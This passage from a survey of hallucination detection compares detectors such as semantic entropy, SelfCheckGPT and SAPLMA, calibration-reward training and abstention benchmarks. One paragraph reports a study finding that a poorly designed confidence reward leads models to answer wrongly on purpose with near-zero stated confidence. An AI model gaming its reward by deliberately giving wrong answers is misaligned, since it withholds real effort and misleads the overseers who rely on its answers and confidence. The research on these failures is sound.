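Semantic entropy performs poorly on repeated errors partly because of the test's design. The researchers chose these errors because the answers did not vary, so their semantic entropy is close to zero, and a correct answer that varies even slightly looks more suspicious. The test still shows a worst-case limit, since a judge who relies only on agreement cannot distinguish a repeated error from an equally stable correct answer.

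This lowers average reliability more when repeated errors are more common. Among the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models that Tan and colleagues compared, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that repeated. If newer models follow the same pattern, sampling will miss a growing share of their errors.

A reader can expose many of the errors a model repeats by comparing its answers with a second model's, without access to either model's internals. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, the larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

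### Text against internal signals

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of these methods. It tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets covering question answering, summaries, mathematics, code and other tasks. The answers came from two Llama models and two Qwen3 models. All the detectors were tested on the same answers, and those that needed more samples used the same five. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention, and the comparison excluded the abstentions.

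The table gives AUCs for answers from Llama-3.1-8B. SelfCheckGPT compares the main answer with the sampled ones, checking for either similarity or contradiction. Perplexity is high when the model gave its own words low probabilities. SAPLMA is a classifier trained on hidden states.

| Detector | Uses | Questions | Summaries | Maths | Code | Tool use | Multilingual |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
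| Stated confidence | Text | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| SelfCheckGPT, similarity | Text | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, contradiction | Text | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Perplexity | Probabilities | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Self-evaluation | Probabilities | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Semantic entropy | Probabilities | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
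| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The ranking of detectors changes with the task. On tool use, where the model must call a program correctly, SAPLMA led by a large margin. On the multilingual test, the similarity version of SelfCheckGPT did better than every detector with access to probabilities or hidden states. The ranking also depends on the model. For summaries by the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUC of 0.70, and no other detector exceeded 0.62. On mathematics with Qwen3-8B, self-evaluation scored 0.77 and SAPLMA 0.75.

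On question answering, a method that reads hidden states did best for all four models, scoring 7 to 18 points above the best text-only method. But CCS, which also reads hidden states, had an AUC of only 0.56 on Llama-3.1-8B's answers.

The comparison favours classifiers such as SAPLMA because they were trained on labelled answers from the same datasets, while the text-only methods had no training. It may also overstate how well the weaker detectors work. None of its more than 500 AUCs is below 0.5, although many are barely above it, so the researchers may have reversed scores that ranked answers the wrong way round. A user could do that only after checking enough answers to know whether higher scores go with right or wrong answers.

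Semantic entropy did much worse here than in *Too Consistent to Detect*. This version used the model's probabilities as well as its text, but with five samples instead of 15. On mathematics, it may also have treated different explanations of the same result as different meanings, which would explain an AUC near chance. SelfCheckGPT used the same five samples, so how answers are compared can matter as much as how many there are.

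*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) provides a fairer test of probabilities against text, because it trained both detectors on the same responses. A small network trained on the 20 highest log-probabilities at each step of a response had an AUC of 0.72 and outperformed the text classifier. Response length alone had an AUC of 0.56. The researchers got the probabilities by running responses from existing datasets through Llama 3.1-8B or Qwen 2.5-7B. Anyone with the text and a copy of either model could do the same, even if a different model wrote the response and its provider returned only text.

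### Error or fabrication?

None of these scores separates fabrication from other errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* divides wrong answers more finely by repeating each question with different wordings and settings. It tests seven uncertainty-based detectors on answers to factual questions from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The results below come from the version in which one of the added instructions invited the model to say "I don't know". The score runs from 0 to 1, with higher values for more suspicious answers.

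| The model's behaviour across all versions of the question | Share of wrong answers | Average score | Missed by detectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right at least once | 64% | 0.42 | 36% |
| Never right, but expressed doubt at least once | 32% | 0.57 | 31% |
| Never right and never expressed doubt | 4% | 0.42 | 50% |

The paper does not count the middle group as hallucinations, and concludes that the detectors respond more to expressed uncertainty than to hallucination. But its definitions allow another interpretation, because the detectors judged only the original version of each question, while a question belongs in the middle group if the model expressed doubt in any version. When the model was not invited to say "I don't know", that group contained only 2% of wrong answers, and the group in which the model never expressed doubt contained 36%. The model therefore probably gave confident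 wrong answers at first to most questions in the middle group, but would admit ignorance when invited to.

Those answers are the closest in the table to fabrications, and the detectors gave them the highest scores. This is some evidence that uncertainty scores track missing information as well as error, but it is weak because the results varied widely between detectors.

The last group could include both learned falsehoods and fabrications that the model always repeats. The paper doesn't examine the training data, so it cannot separate the two. The detectors missed half of this group on average, but the group was small, so these misses would have little effect on overall accuracy.

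### Training a model to state its confidence

Mason and Anand claim that no training signal would lead a text-only model to match its stated confidence to its accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained a model to do this by rewarding each answer with

R = z − (q − z)²

where z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right. If it states 100% confidence, its expected reward is 0.40. If it states 70%, its expected reward is 0.49, the highest possible. In general, a model that is right with probability p does best by stating p, and then expects a reward of p². It therefore also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

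They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing some of the documents that the model needed in many of them. On new HotpotQA questions, the calibration error was 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers. They then used six test sets from outside the training data, covering trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and mathematics:

| Model | Correct answers | AUC of stated confidence | Calibration error |
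|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 40 points |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 53.9% | 0.50 | 46 points |
| Rewarded for correct answers and calibration | 56.2% | 0.68 | 21 points |

Training can therefore put information about accuracy into the text, and some of it carries over to unfamiliar subjects. On the same six sets, signals from the model rewarded only for correct answers were less informative. The average probability of its answer tokens had an AUC of 0.60, and a simple classifier that read its hidden states had an AUC of 0.53. The comparison is not exact because the two models gave different answers, but text was not obviously worse than these signals.

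This is good evidence against Mason and Anand's claim as a statement about average reliability, but it does not show that text is reliable in the worst case. An AUC of 0.68 leaves many confident errors, and the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. Claims that nobody can check remain untested, as in Gao and colleagues' abstention tests.

A badly designed reward can lead a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) study such rewards in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. One of them gives 1 + ln q for a correct answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. If a model has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward for trying to answer correctly is at most −0.19. It can get nearly zero by deliberately answering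 wrongly and stating almost no confidence. At a 90% chance, trying to answer correctly earns about 0.57, so the model gains from deliberate wrong answers only on harder questions. The researchers observed this pattern in practical datasets.

They also prove that the penalties proposed by Kalai and colleagues lead to rewards without this problem. Suppose the model takes a test at every possible confidence threshold and answers only where its stated confidence, q, is above the threshold. Its scores, added with equal weight, total q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The model then does best by making an honest attempt and stating its true confidence.

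### How often current models abstain

The simplest way for a model to show in its text that it lacks information is to abstain. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both described the subject of a question correctly 38.8% of the time. Llama was wrong on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, and they abstained on the rest. When the models answered, Llama was therefore right 56% of the time and Gemma 40%, so an answer from Llama was better evidence, on average, that the model knew the subject. Newer models abstained more often, including GPT-5-Mini (50%) and Claude Sonnet 4 (49%). *KGHaluBench* warns that this much abstention makes them less useful.

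Questions about things that do not exist test fabrication more directly, because no accurate source could support a description of them. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models with such questions. They hallucinated 33% of the time when asked what an invented term meant and 16% when asked whether the thing existed, so a reader can learn something by first asking whether a thing exists. Rates ranged from 7% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73% for Gemma 3. The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones.

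*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) reports how often the leading models of 2026 abstained on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. When the correct option was present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions and ChatGPT 5.6 Terra on none. The Gemini models abstained on about 6%, the Claude models on 36% to 49%, and ChatGPT Astra on 63%. Abstaining is not necessarily a mistake, since a model may lack the knowledge to identify the correct option.

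The researchers then replaced the correct option with a wrong one, so that abstaining was the only right response. The abstention rate rose by only 5 percentage points on average, and by 11 at most. The increase was statistically significant for only two of the eight models. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Terra must still have chosen a wrong option at least 88% of the time.

Whether these models abstain is therefore a very weak sign of whether a correct option was available. If half the questions had a correct option and half did not, a judge who saw only whether a model had abstained could identify the kind of question correctly at most about 56% of the time. A judge who also read the chosen option and knew some Arctic science could do better.
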